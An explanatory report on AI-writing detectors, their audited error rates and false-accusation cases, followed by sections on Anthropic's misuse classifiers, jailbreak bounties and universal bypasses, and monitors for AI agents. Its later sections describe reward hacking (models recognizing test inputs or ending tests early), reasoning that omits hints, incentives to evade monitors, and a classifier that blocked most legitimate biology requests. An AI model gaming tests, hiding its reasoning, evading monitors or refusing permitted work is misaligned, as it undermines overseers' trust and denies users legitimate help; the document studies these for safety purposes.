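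| Innocent texts | False flags | Highest true rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| 160 student assignments | 0 | 1.9% |
| 200 texts from RAID | 0 | 1.5% |
| 306 journal abstracts | 0 | 1.0% |
| 495 passages by known authors | 0 | 0.6% |
| 1,992 passages in six genres (Pangram at 0.5) | 0 | 0.15% |
| 20,100 web pages | 2 | 0.03% |

In the earlier example of a university with 9,000 honest essays, a rate of 0.6% would mean 54 false accusations. The web pages are the closest test of Pangram's advertised rate of 0.0041%, and the results are compatible with it. To rule out a higher rate, an auditor would need about 73,000 human-written texts with no false flags.

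The limit of 0.6% assumes independent passages, but Epoch AI took five from each author. If a detector's verdict depended entirely on the author's style, 495 passages would provide no more information than 99, and the limit would rise to 3%. The correct limit is probably between the two. The admissions essays suggest that errors don't cluster strongly by author, but they don't show whether the same is true of short stories or physics papers.

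Such a calculation doesn't help if the sample is unrepresentative. Published authors have editors and years of practice, which most students lack. Jabarian and Imas took their human passages from public collections, including old novels and Amazon and Yelp reviews, which are also convenient sources of training data for vendors. If a detector was trained on some of these passages, its perfect score on them partly reflects memorization. Private admissions essays avoid this problem, which is another reason to give them more weight.

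In a set of non-English texts, Pangram 4 caught 71% of the machine-written ones, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. Its results in English therefore don't apply to a university that teaches in another language.

Audits also go out of date quickly. The four that give a version number for Pangram tested 3.1, 3.2, 3.3.2 and 4, so no two examined the same version. Later vendor tests only partly make up for this. GPTZero's *Product Comparison* reports results for GPTZero 5.0b and Pangram 4 on several outside test sets, including Epoch AI's. Because Epoch AI has published its data, vendors can see which texts their detectors fail on. A better score on those texts is therefore weaker evidence than the original audit, although nothing suggests that either company trained on the test passages.

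The biggest gap is that Jabarian and Imas, Epoch AI, and Isley and colleagues did not test Turnitin, which many universities rely on. A university that subscribes to Turnitin could fill part of this gap by testing it on essays written before ChatGPT was released. If the university ran 3,000 of these essays at its own settings and found no false flags, it could put the false positive rate for that kind of writing below about 0.1%.

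## Cases of false accusation and how institutions responded

The best-documented court case about an AI detector involves Turnitin, which the main independent audits left out. In November 2024 Orion Newby, in his first semester at Adelphi University in New York State, submitted an essay on Christianity and Islam for a history course. Newby is autistic, and a tutor from the university's disability support program had helped him with it. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave the essay a zero and reported him for using AI. Turnitin had rated the essay 100% AI-generated, and Newsday reports that Oelze also thought it lacked the voice he associated with Newby or any other college student.

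Newby denied using AI. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, ZeroGPT and one made by Grammarly, and both gave a 0% chance of AI authorship. Oelze wrote that Newby had admitted using Grammarly's writing assistant, but Newby said he had mentioned only a tutor's help with grammar. The university's academic integrity officer, Michael LaCombe, upheld the report, ordered Newby to attend a plagiarism workshop, and rejected his appeal. A second finding against him could have led to expulsion. Newby sued, and his mother told Newsday that the family spent a six-figure sum on the case.

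In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, New York trial judge Marber (2026) annulled the finding against Newby because of how Adelphi had reached it, and ordered the university to clear his record. After the finding, Oelze had emailed Newby to say that he had expected the integrity office to make up its own mind, and had advised him to contest the result. Marber held that this email undermined the accusation. She also found that LaCombe had failed to consider the two favourable detector results, that Newby never got the adviser the university's rules promised him, and that he had no meaningful appeal because it went to the person who had made the original decision.

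The judge did not rule on whether Turnitin works or whether Newby used AI. Adelphi had defended Turnitin in its filings as "reliable, accurate and an important tool", and the ruling does not contradict that.

The two clean results were worth considering, but they were weak evidence. If a detector misses half of AI essays and almost never flags a human one, a clean result only halves the odds that AI wrote the essay. A student who used AI could also keep trying detectors until two of them returned clean results.

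Steptoe's *AI and plagiarism in higher education*, a law firm's guide for universities, discusses the case alongside *Yang v. Neprash*, in which a federal court in Minnesota sided with a university in October 2025. The university had expelled a doctoral student over an exam because his answers didn't match his earlier style and contained ideas that the course had not covered. It hadn't relied on a detector. The court dismissed his complaint because he had received detailed notice, an advocate, a full chance to present evidence and a right of appeal. Both courts ruled on procedure, so a university could satisfy them and still punish an innocent student if it gave him a fair hearing first.

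### What institutional records show

There are few figures on how many accusations universities later drop. Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 alleged cases of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI, according to Y94's *University wrongly accused students of AI cheating using flawed AI detection software* (2025). Its deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, called those figures "substantially overstated" but said the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigating. The university stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025.

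That quarter is a share of referrals, not of all honest work, so it is not a false positive rate. If 1,500 of the 6,000 referrals were wrong and honest students handed in 150,000 pieces of work that year, the false positive rate would be 1%, which many people would call good. Some of the dismissed cases may also have involved cheating, and some of the upheld ones may not have, because a panel has to decide even when it can't prove anything either way.

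The delays also harmed students. One nursing student spent six months under investigation, with "results withheld" on her transcript while she was applying for graduate jobs. The university told another student that ten weeks was well within the time allowed, and blamed a high volume of referrals and too few staff (RNZ, 2025). Broadley said the university regretted the effect on some students. Detectors make it easy to start a case, but each one still takes a person hours to finish, so a detector that officially only refers work for human review can refer more cases than staff can handle.

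In England and Wales, students who have exhausted their university's own procedures can complain to an ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator. Its *Casework note* on these cases states that the burden of proof is on the university. It also says that complaints about AI remain few, perhaps because many universities give first offenders light penalties.

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator, the student ombudsman, published six cases in July 2025. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* (2025) describes them as a rebuke to universities that relied too heavily on software, but the individual summaries are more mixed. In one, from the ombudsman's *AI and academic misconduct*, a student pointed out that the same software had flagged an earlier essay, which the university had then accepted as the student's own. The ombudsman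 upheld the complaint, although it was satisfied that the panel had considered the essay itself and hadn't relied only on the detector. It rejected a complaint from another student, who had admitted in an oral examination that AI helped write the dissertation.

Several institutions have switched off their detectors, though not always because of errors. Arcadia University let its contract with Turnitin lapse on legal advice because the company had changed the terms, according to *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026), the university's notice to staff and students. Indiana University's Kelley School of Business no longer approves detection tools because it considers them "highly unreliable", Goldbach reports in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (2026). That description fits many free detectors but is hard to reconcile with how the best commercial ones performed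 on ordinary prose in independent audits.

### Professional writers

Students flagged by AI detectors have a procedure, even if a flawed one, but freelancers may have none. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, sent a writing sample to a prospective client, who emailed back that several detectors had flagged it. McGraw replied that she had written it herself, but didn't press further because the job was minor. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), the client confirms that she ran the detectors but says she chose someone else for experience and fit. McGraw was paid for the sample and believes the flags lost her the larger job. It isn't possible to establish whether they did, and no rule required the client to give a reason.

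Someone publicly claimed that AI had written part of a year-old essay by Freddie deBoer, citing a Pangram result. DeBoer denied it. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) recounts that he submitted the passage, about 300 words, and got the same result of 100% AI with high confidence. He then submitted the whole essay of about 5,000 words, including that passage, and Pangram rated it 100% human, also with high confidence. When he cut the passage into smaller pieces, Pangram rated those as human too.

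These results contradict each other, probably because Pangram scores a text one window at a time. The passage on its own roughly fills one window, but in the full essay the window borders probably fell elsewhere, so the passage was scored together with some of the surrounding text. DeBoer found that he could exploit this. AI text placed inside human text could pass as human, which would help someone trying to evade detection, and human text placed inside AI text could be labelled AI.

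The case also shows that an accuser can make a false accusation more likely by testing many passages and posting only one that the detector flags. A 5,000-word essay contains about 16 passages of 300 words. If a detector wrongly flags one such passage in 200, and its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags at least one of the 16 is about 8%.

DeBoer adds that many people misread the percentage. Pangram's "100% AI" is an estimate of how much of the text a machine wrote, and Pangram reports its confidence separately. Turnitin's percentage is also a share of the text, so the 100% in Newby's case was not a measure of the software's confidence.

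### The Caine Prize dispute

In October 2026 the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza won the £10,000 Caine Prize for African Writing for his story "The Blue Fighter". Days later the journalist Vauhini Vara wrote in *The Atlantic* that the story seemed to be AI-generated. The detector Pangram had flagged all of it except a quotation from someone else's poem. The prize's chair, Ellah Wakatama, complained that the magazine had contacted her on a Friday and published that Sunday, according to the BBC's *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story* (2026).

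Kundizeza denied using AI. He told the Associated Press that he had drawn on his own family's life during Zimbabwe's economic collapse (Mutsaka, 2026, *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI*). He answered those who found the story unlike his earlier work by saying that writers don't work from one template and can improve a great deal in five years.

On 11 November the Caine Prize announced that the award stands. Its reviewers had interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that first published the story, and had hired an independent forensic investigator to examine the data stored in his files. They found four Word drafts, up to 27 hours of writing and editing, and "no evidence" that he had used generative AI. The board considers the matter closed.

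*The Atlantic* has not withdrawn its claim. It told NPR that Pangram had rated all 25 earlier winners as fully human, so the possibility that Pangram was right about this one was a matter of public interest (*A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award*, 2026). The comparison is some evidence against the idea that Pangram flags any polished African fiction, but 25 clean results are compatible with a false positive rate as high as about 12% on stories of this kind. The earlier winning stories are also old enough that some may have been in Pangram's training data.

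The audits suggest that a Pangram flag on a long passage of English is substantial evidence of AI use. A documented history of drafts is substantial evidence of human authorship, and *The Atlantic* didn't have that evidence when it published. The prize has released only a summary of the drafts, so outsiders can't repeat the check. Nobody has shown that Kundizeza used AI. The public evidence for it is a score and some readers' impressions of the style, and the evidence against it is the author's account and the review.

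The organizers of two other prizes investigated similar accusations in 2026. The Commonwealth Foundation found the allegations against its winner, Jamir Nazir, unfounded. The Prix Goncourt's organizers dropped Thélyson Orélien's novel from their longlist, though he denies using AI. NPR notes that all the accused authors were nonwhite, and Wakatama calls this racism. Her charge doesn't depend on the software being biased, because a detector with the same error rate for everyone would still harm one group more if editors and journalists mostly scanned that group's work. Auditing the detector would not reveal this.

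### Why an average does not settle a case

The linguist Emily Bender (2026) wrote about the Caine dispute in *Pangram is not an oracle*, a week after it broke. Responding to people who kept telling her that Pangram was extremely accurate, she argues that an accuracy figure describes results across a whole collection of test texts and doesn't establish whether the verdict on one story is right. She adds that judging a detector requires both of its error rates, because a program can bring either one to zero by giving every text the same label.

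Bender objects that Pangram advertises its detection and false positive rates separately. On one page of its website, Pangram reports that it caught 998 of 1,000 texts by a new Gemini model, but it doesn't give a false positive rate. On another, it reports no false positives on 25,996 student essays, but doesn't give a detection rate. She also finds the second result suspicious because a perfect score often means that test material has leaked into the training data.

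She may be too suspicious on that last point. The Week's *Pangram* (2026) gives Pangram's advertised error rate as one in 24,000. At that rate, a detector would make about one error on 25,996 essays, and about a third of the time it would make none. Leakage is still possible, but the absence of errors is only weak evidence of it.

Bender is right on her main point that a detector's average performance can't decide an individual case, but it is still evidence about that case, just as a medical test's record is evidence about a patient's result. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the test texts resemble the text in question and on how likely AI use was to begin with. There is now decent evidence on the first point for student essays in English, but much less for literary short stories by Zimbabwean writers. Bender also notes a page on Pangram's website with the headline "AI is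 Writing Prize-Winning Fiction", which is supported only by Pangram's own scores. Each new flag then looks like part of a trend, although nobody has independently confirmed the flags that make up the trend.

Plagiarism cases are usually easier to settle because a panel can compare a copied paragraph with its dated source. A detector's score gives the panel no source to check. Markus Goldbach, who built plagiarism checkers for a decade, describes this difference correctly, although he has an interest in it because he now sells software that records how a text was written. The closest thing to a matched source in AI cases is an invented reference, which a librarian can check. In a case summarized by the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, Turnitin had flagged a postgraduate's essay, and some of the essay's references didn't exist. The student blamed poor record-keeping and supplied the correct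 sources and earlier drafts, but the university upheld the charge.

The ombudsman's rule puts the burden of proof on the university, but in practice the accused person tends to have to supply the evidence, because there is no source to examine. Oelze himself told Newby that Adelphi's system "defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again". NeurIPS openly asked 123 authors for version histories. People who write by hand, overwrite one file or delete their notes have little to show, and until recently they had no reason to keep such records.

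### How honest people adapt

McGraw now avoids certain words and constructions, has given up the dashes she learned to use in journalism school, and sometimes leaves out commas in the hope that the inconsistency will look human. The Week reports that *Slate* writer Alex Kirshner runs his work through Pangram before publication and has rewritten his own sentences to pass its check. HEPI (2026) found growing anxiety among British students about misconduct accusations.

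These writers are behaving like evaders, although the work is their own. Their changes protect only themselves and often make the prose slightly worse. The changes may not work, either. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that detector results depend on patterns across a whole piece, not on a single dash.

For an honest student worried about a false accusation, running an essay through a humanizer is probably the worst option. Many humanizers are language models, so the student would be submitting AI-written sentences, and the better detectors now train on humanizer output.

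### The case for keeping detectors

Dropping detectors altogether because of these cases would also harm people. Honest students compete for grades and jobs with people who had a machine do the work, and if employers stop trusting degrees, honest graduates lose the most. The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice as many by February 2023, when its editor, Neil Clarke, had to close submissions temporarily. Reading machine-written stories leaves him less time for everyone else's. The Authors Guild, which has compared the climate around detectors to witch hunts, also warns that undetected AI writing can make readers lose trust in authors and publishers.

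Relying on human judgement isn't safe either. The Minnesota professors used no detector, and their conclusion ended a doctorate. Part of Oelze's case against Newby was his sense that the essay lacked a student's voice, an impression that hours of work with a tutor could plausibly have produced. A university can test a detector on old essays, but it usually does not know how often a given professor's suspicions are wrong.

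Defenders of the tools can also point out that the publicized cases contain few proven errors. Newby won on procedural grounds. McGraw's and deBoer's cases rest on their own word, which there is no particular reason to doubt. NPR does report a clear detector error involving the science writer Janelle Shane. In late 2022, a detector gave a 98.7% probability that a machine had written a passage from her 2019 book. Callison-Burch suggests this happened because text from a language model's training data is unusually predictable to that model. But that was an early detector, and the best current products do far better on old prose.

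It is almost impossible to prove that a text written since ChatGPT appeared was not AI-generated, so proven false accusations would be rare even if false accusations were common.

Published cases of false accusation cannot establish a detector's error rate. Reporters hear from people who deny the charge, and both innocent and guilty people do that. They hear most often from people with the money or reputation to fight, and seldom from a first-year student who accepts a workshop to close the case. Nobody counts the honest texts that passed. The cases do show how an error harms the accused and how little they can do about it.

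### What institutions do instead

Steptoe advises universities to treat a flag as a lead to follow up with the student. This takes little effort and is consistent with Turnitin's own recommendation, but it fails when the same people simply reread the same essay with the score in mind. Under the ombudsman's more demanding guidance, universities should show the student the detector's report, explain which parts of the work look suspicious and why, ask for notes and drafts, and consider whether a disability or a second language might explain the style.

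Drafts are the natural next source of evidence, and they seem to have saved Kundizeza's prize. Goldbach wants universities to grade the drafting process along with the result, and points out that a paraphrasing tool cannot fake a history of thought. But a student can ask a current model for four successive drafts with plausible wrong turns, then use software to type them into a document over several weeks. Once universities use draft records to decide who passes, the records become another test, and anyone who can produce a convincing record will have an advantage. For now, draft records are still stronger evidence than a detector score, partly because few people have had reason to forge them.

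Oral exams are harder to fake, and one student confessed during one, but they test memory as well as authorship. In a 2025 case, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator upheld a complaint from an international student who said the long delay between submission and the oral exam had affected their recall. Goldbach adds that oral exams favour people who think fast and speak easily. Newby, who has language and auditory processing disorders, might have done badly in an oral exam about an essay he had written himself.

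Supervised assessment avoids the question of authorship by controlling the conditions in which students write. England's university regulator, the Office for Students, leaned towards this approach in *Making AI work for students* (November 2026). The regulator and the charity Advance HE spoke to more than 300 students and staff from over 120 institutions. They concluded that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised work to a high standard, that detectors do not identify AI use consistently and reliably, and that universities usually can't establish whether a student followed the rules. They wrote that secure assessments "will often be the most effective". The research drew on these conversations and existing literature and did not test any detectors, so it is better evidence of what universities can enforce in practice than of any product's error rate.

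The press took this as a call to bring back exams, and academics objected within days. Rust (2026), in *Don't throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, argues that protecting the integrity of assessment doesn't require scrapping coursework. A provost quoted in Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams 'the worst thing we could do'* (2026) considers pen-and-paper tests a poor measure of students' skills. A three-hour exam can't show whether someone can research a question for six weeks. A university could keep the long essay for practice and feedback and attach most of the marks to supervised work, which would greatly reduce both the benefit of cheating and the harm of a false flag. But it would also mean giving up the grade on the long essay, which in some subjects is the main work that needs assessing.

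Publishers can't supervise writers as they work, as an examination hall allows. Clarke doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors, but he thinks they could help editors who check the results, and he would have a suspicious submission "end in rejection, not an accusation". This protects the writer's reputation, but a writer who is wrongly rejected will never learn why. The Caine Prize has written rules instead. For 2027 it requires a declaration about AI with every story and excludes AI-generated text even if a person has edited it. It will run a detector only if the writer consents, according to Entangled Text's *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026). The consent rule doesn't bind outsiders, such as the journalist whose use of Pangram started this year's dispute.

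## Classifiers that block misuse of AI models

An AI company runs the model that writes the answer, so it can check both the request and the reply, whereas a publisher receives only a finished manuscript. The company's classifiers are meant to block information that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Some users try to get this information anyway, and a technique that succeeds is called a bypass, or jailbreak.

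Companies worry most about universal bypasses, which work on most questions in a field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains that these matter most because an amateur trying to make a weapon needs detailed help with many steps and can't tell when an answer is wrong. One leaked answer does little for someone trying to make a nerve agent, whereas a student evading an essay detector succeeds as soon as one essay gets through. A classifier that occasionally lets an answer through can therefore still prevent most of this misuse.

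### From written rules to a classifier

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. The model may give a recipe for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A version of Claude without safety training then writes requests in every category, along with harmless and harmful answers. Software multiplies these examples by translating, rephrasing and rewriting them in the style of known bypasses, and another model invents new attacks. Anthropic adds more harmless requests and trains smaller language models to distinguish between harmful and harmless text.

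This is adversarial training that starts before any real attack. If a new kind of misuse appears, staff can edit the rules and generate new examples. The rules about permitted content also matter, because a classifier trained without examples of ordinary school chemistry tends to block anything that mentions chemicals.

In the first version, one classifier read the request and another read the answer as the model wrote it. After each token, the second classifier estimated whether the complete answer would turn out harmful, and it cut the answer off as soon as its score *s* reached the threshold *τ*:

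block if the highest of *s*₁, *s*₂, … *s*ₜ ≥ *τ*

The check runs continuously because the company can't take back words that the user has already read. But this gives the classifier many chances to raise a false alarm during a long harmless answer.

### The first version under attack

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype of its classifier system and offered up to $15,000 for a universal bypass. Of these, 183 took an active part, according to Anthropic's 2025 summary of the *Constitutional Classifiers* paper. They spent well over 3,000 hours (Sharma and colleagues' central estimate is 4,720) trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. One report appeared to succeed, but this was due to a programming error that let through up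 to 128 more tokens after the classifier had raised a flag.

The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be a usable product, so Anthropic built a lighter version. On 10,000 machine-written attacks, this version cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It increased computation by 23.7% and the share of ordinary requests that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points. That increase is about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which chance could explain. The thousands of hours of human attacks were on the prototype, while the low refusal rate is for the lighter version, so it would be a mistake to cite them as results for the same system.

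In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make a model protected by classifiers answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal bypass and another to be a borderline case. The 339 people who passed at least one level spent a total of about 3,700 hours on the attempt.

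The test differed from real use for both sides. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would not learn so easily. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could have updated them in normal operation.

### A cheap check, then a stronger one

In further testing, some answers looked harmless unless the classifier could also read the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore had a single classifier read the whole exchange. This worked better but used 50% more compute, so they put a check that uses much less compute in front of it.

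That check is a linear probe. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of internal numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each one by a learned weight and adds up the results:

probability of harm = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into a probability. The model has already computed *a*, so the probe adds almost no computation. Training averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens, which stops a single odd word from raising an alarm.

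The probe screens all traffic. When its score is high enough, the exchange goes to a stronger classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores (55% probe, 45% classifier) determines whether the system flags it. In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges, or fewer than one in a hundred of those the probe sent on. This was a shadow deployment, which normally means that the system records its decisions without acting on them.

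Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted a weakness as serious if exploiting it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives.

| Design | Attempts by testers | Serious weaknesses | Per 100,000 attempts | Traffic refused | Added computing, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100% |
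| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then a classifier (final system) | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found no universal bypass. The one serious weakness took 30 hours to find.

The saving in computing is beyond doubt, but the gain in security is less certain. At the rebuilt first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to find 3.7 serious weaknesses, and would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals, which compares 0.05% with the original 0.38 percentage points. Compared with the rebuilt first version, the drop is only about a third.

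### What testing hours can show

If testers find bypasses at a steady average rate, the 3/*n* limit for clean results applies to hours as well as texts. Finding no bypasses in 1,736 hours is compatible with a rate of about one every 580 hours, and ten people working full-time would work 580 hours in about a week and a half.

Hours of testing also vary far more than essays do, depending on who is testing. Nobody broke the prototype in thousands of hours. When Anthropic rebuilt the same basic design to refuse much less often, testers found four bypasses that worked on every question, and they reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The prototype probably held up partly because it refused so much, and the later testers may have learned from the earlier ones.

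Automated search is a bigger problem for this kind of evidence. Bounty hunters found no universal bypass of the third design in the table, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts with automated tools did. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, announced an automated technique that produces universal bypasses of the best-defended systems. Anthropic's researchers then tried automated optimization on the company's deployed biology classifier. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 92% to 100% of 25 forbidden requests got past it, with almost no loss in the quality of the model's answers.

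That result shows that the classifier alone is not close to unbeatable. The same thing happened to text detectors once researchers optimized a generator against them. But the test measured only the classifier, not the whole service. Anthropic can also close users' accounts, a risk its staff presumably didn't face during the test.

### Why this gate may still hold better than a text detector

A student can write an essay with any model on any computer, and the school receives only the text. But someone who wants help that only Claude can provide has to use it on Anthropic's machines, where a probe can read the model's internal activations, which outsiders don't receive.

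The attacker also gets little feedback, since blocked users never see the classifier's score. An answer that gets through may be vague or wrong. Unlike a student, who can judge a generated essay by reading it, the attacker can find out only by trying to follow the answer, which is slow and dangerous.

Testers made 198,000 attempts to get past the final system and found one serious weakness. If Anthropic closed an account after 100 suspicious attempts, an attacker making that many would need about 2,000 accounts. For its most capable models, Anthropic now keeps all traffic for 30 days, including that of business customers, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. It also pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets for bypasses, according to its May 2025 description of its safeguards. When Anthropic learns of a bypass, it can retrain the classifier and switch every user to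 the new version at once.

Bypasses used to make models noticeably worse at the task, as rewriting often damages an essay, but this drawback for attackers is fading. Zhu and colleagues tested 28 bypasses on science questions and found an average loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and 7.7% for the much stronger Opus 4.6. They advise companies not to count on this loss when arguing that a model is safe.

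Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to bypasses, and aims to make them so slow and expensive to find that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely. This goal is more modest and more realistic than the one schools set for text detectors.

### Fable 5 and its rivals

The release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 put this approach under political and technical pressure. The model's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. A public bounty for bypassing them drew about 100,000 attempts over some 1,000 hours. SC Media reports that it produced two bypasses for specific tasks but no universal one. In a brief early test, the AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal bypass.

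Within days a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real bypass (SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). Then researchers at Amazon got the model to identify software flaws that its classifiers should have stopped it from discussing, and in one case to write code that exploited a flaw. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the model off for everyone.

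Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor, since several weaker models could find the same flaws. In Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official called the company's response reckless. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and users regained access on 1 July. That rate applies to one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one, just as a text detector's score on familiar humanizers is weak evidence of how well it would handle unfamiliar ones.

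The two sides had no agreed way to rate the severity of a bypass. Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 that takes into account how far a bypass gets an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much skill it requires and how easily others could find it. By that standard, a count of bypasses is of little use unless it also gives their severity.

Other companies' classifiers range from comparable to very weak. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested four leading models in July 2026 with 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 chosen by experts. They called a combination universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one field.

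| Model | Universal bypasses among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, the kind that beat Anthropic's classifier in the laboratory. The two zeros show little more than that a company can stop the common techniques. OpenAI's safeguards have failed against stronger attacks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute's testers got hacking advice out of a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours.

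The weak results matter even to a company with strong safeguards, because an attacker blocked by one model can switch to another. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of the institute's testing, reports universal bypasses in every system it had tested by late 2025. But the effort required had risen sharply for some of them. The institute's experts needed ten minutes to break one leading model and over seven hours to break another released six months later.

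### Users whom the gate wrongly refuses

When a classifier wrongly flags a legitimate question, the user gets a refusal or a weaker model's answer. This does much less harm than wrongly accusing a student, so a company can tolerate flags that are nearly all wrong. Suppose a million requests include 20 dangerous ones, and a classifier flags 500 requests, or 0.05%, including all 20. Then 96% of the flags fall on innocent users. It would be disgraceful for a university to accuse students on such evidence, but a company may be justified in withholding 480 legitimate answers to stop 20 dangerous ones. This is harder to justify if the company also closes accounts based on flags, since an honest biologist may set off the classifier every day.

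Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, by setting its classifiers' thresholds so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. For Fable 5 it left a larger safety margin than ever and blocked almost all biology requests at launch. Fewer than 5% of sessions triggered any of the classifiers and most users never noticed them, but the refusals were so concentrated in biology that biologists could hardly use the model for work.

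In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules with advice from outside experts and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. People asking about symptoms or lab results benefited most. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may need to grow the same virus and could send the same request word for word. The total variation distance between their requests is then zero, and no classifier that reads only the request and answer can separate them, however well it is trained. The requests differ only in who sends them, so Anthropic has begun to verify life scientists and give them looser safeguards. Security professionals have a similar problem, because breaking into a client's network with permission looks much like breaking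 in without it.

### Models without a gate

None of this applies to open-weight models, which people download and run on their own machines. The AI Security Institute notes that users can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals and switch off any classifier that comes with it. The developer can't close an account or fix a weakness in copies that other people hold. A company's classifiers can therefore withhold a piece of knowledge only until an open-weight model can provide it. The institute sees early signs that developers could leave some dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, but it isn't yet clear how precisely this would work in practice.

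## Monitors that watch AI agents

The classifiers in the last section check what a user asks a model and what the model answers. An AI agent takes many steps on its own, such as running commands, editing files and sending messages, so the agent itself can cause harm. Developers therefore use monitors, detectors that look for signs of misbehaviour in those steps.

Most experiments on monitors concern reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the task the score is meant to measure. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Researchers like to study this kind of cheating because they can verify it automatically. Sabotage and data theft would matter more, but there is much less evidence about how well monitors catch them.

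### What a monitor can read

A monitor can read an agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting) or its internal activity. Actions are what affect the world, but they often leave the agent's purpose unclear. For example, an agent might end a test program early by mistake or to make the tests appear to pass.

Whether a monitor catches an agent's misbehavior often depends on whether it can read the agent's chain of thought. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI researchers had an older model, GPT-4o, look for reward hacking by the company's most advanced model at the time. GPT-4o did much better when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only actions and outputs. When the model cheated by ending tests early, GPT-4o caught 95% of cases with the chain of thought and 60% without it, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026).

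Models also leave things out of their reasoning. Naru News describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into its questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, it mentioned the hint only about one time in four.

A model's internal activity may reveal more than its text does. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which monitors saw part of a small model's reasoning about a harmful request and had to predict whether its answer would be safe. A language model that read the text scored 64%, where 50% is guessing. A linear probe, a simple classifier of the kind Anthropic runs on its models' activations, scored 71%. But a probe has to learn from labeled examples, and there are none for kinds of misbehaviour that haven't happened yet.

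### How a monitor becomes a training target

Makers of humanizers deliberately train against text detectors, but a developer can train an agent against its own monitor without meaning to. The most direct way is to include the monitor's verdict in the reward, so the agent gains points for finishing a task and loses points when the monitor flags it.

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (2026) analyzes the incentives this creates. Suppose that breaking a safety rule earns the agent an extra reward *g*, that the monitor notices with probability *q*, and that the penalty is *P*. On average, breaking the rule pays whenever:

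*g* > *q* × *P*

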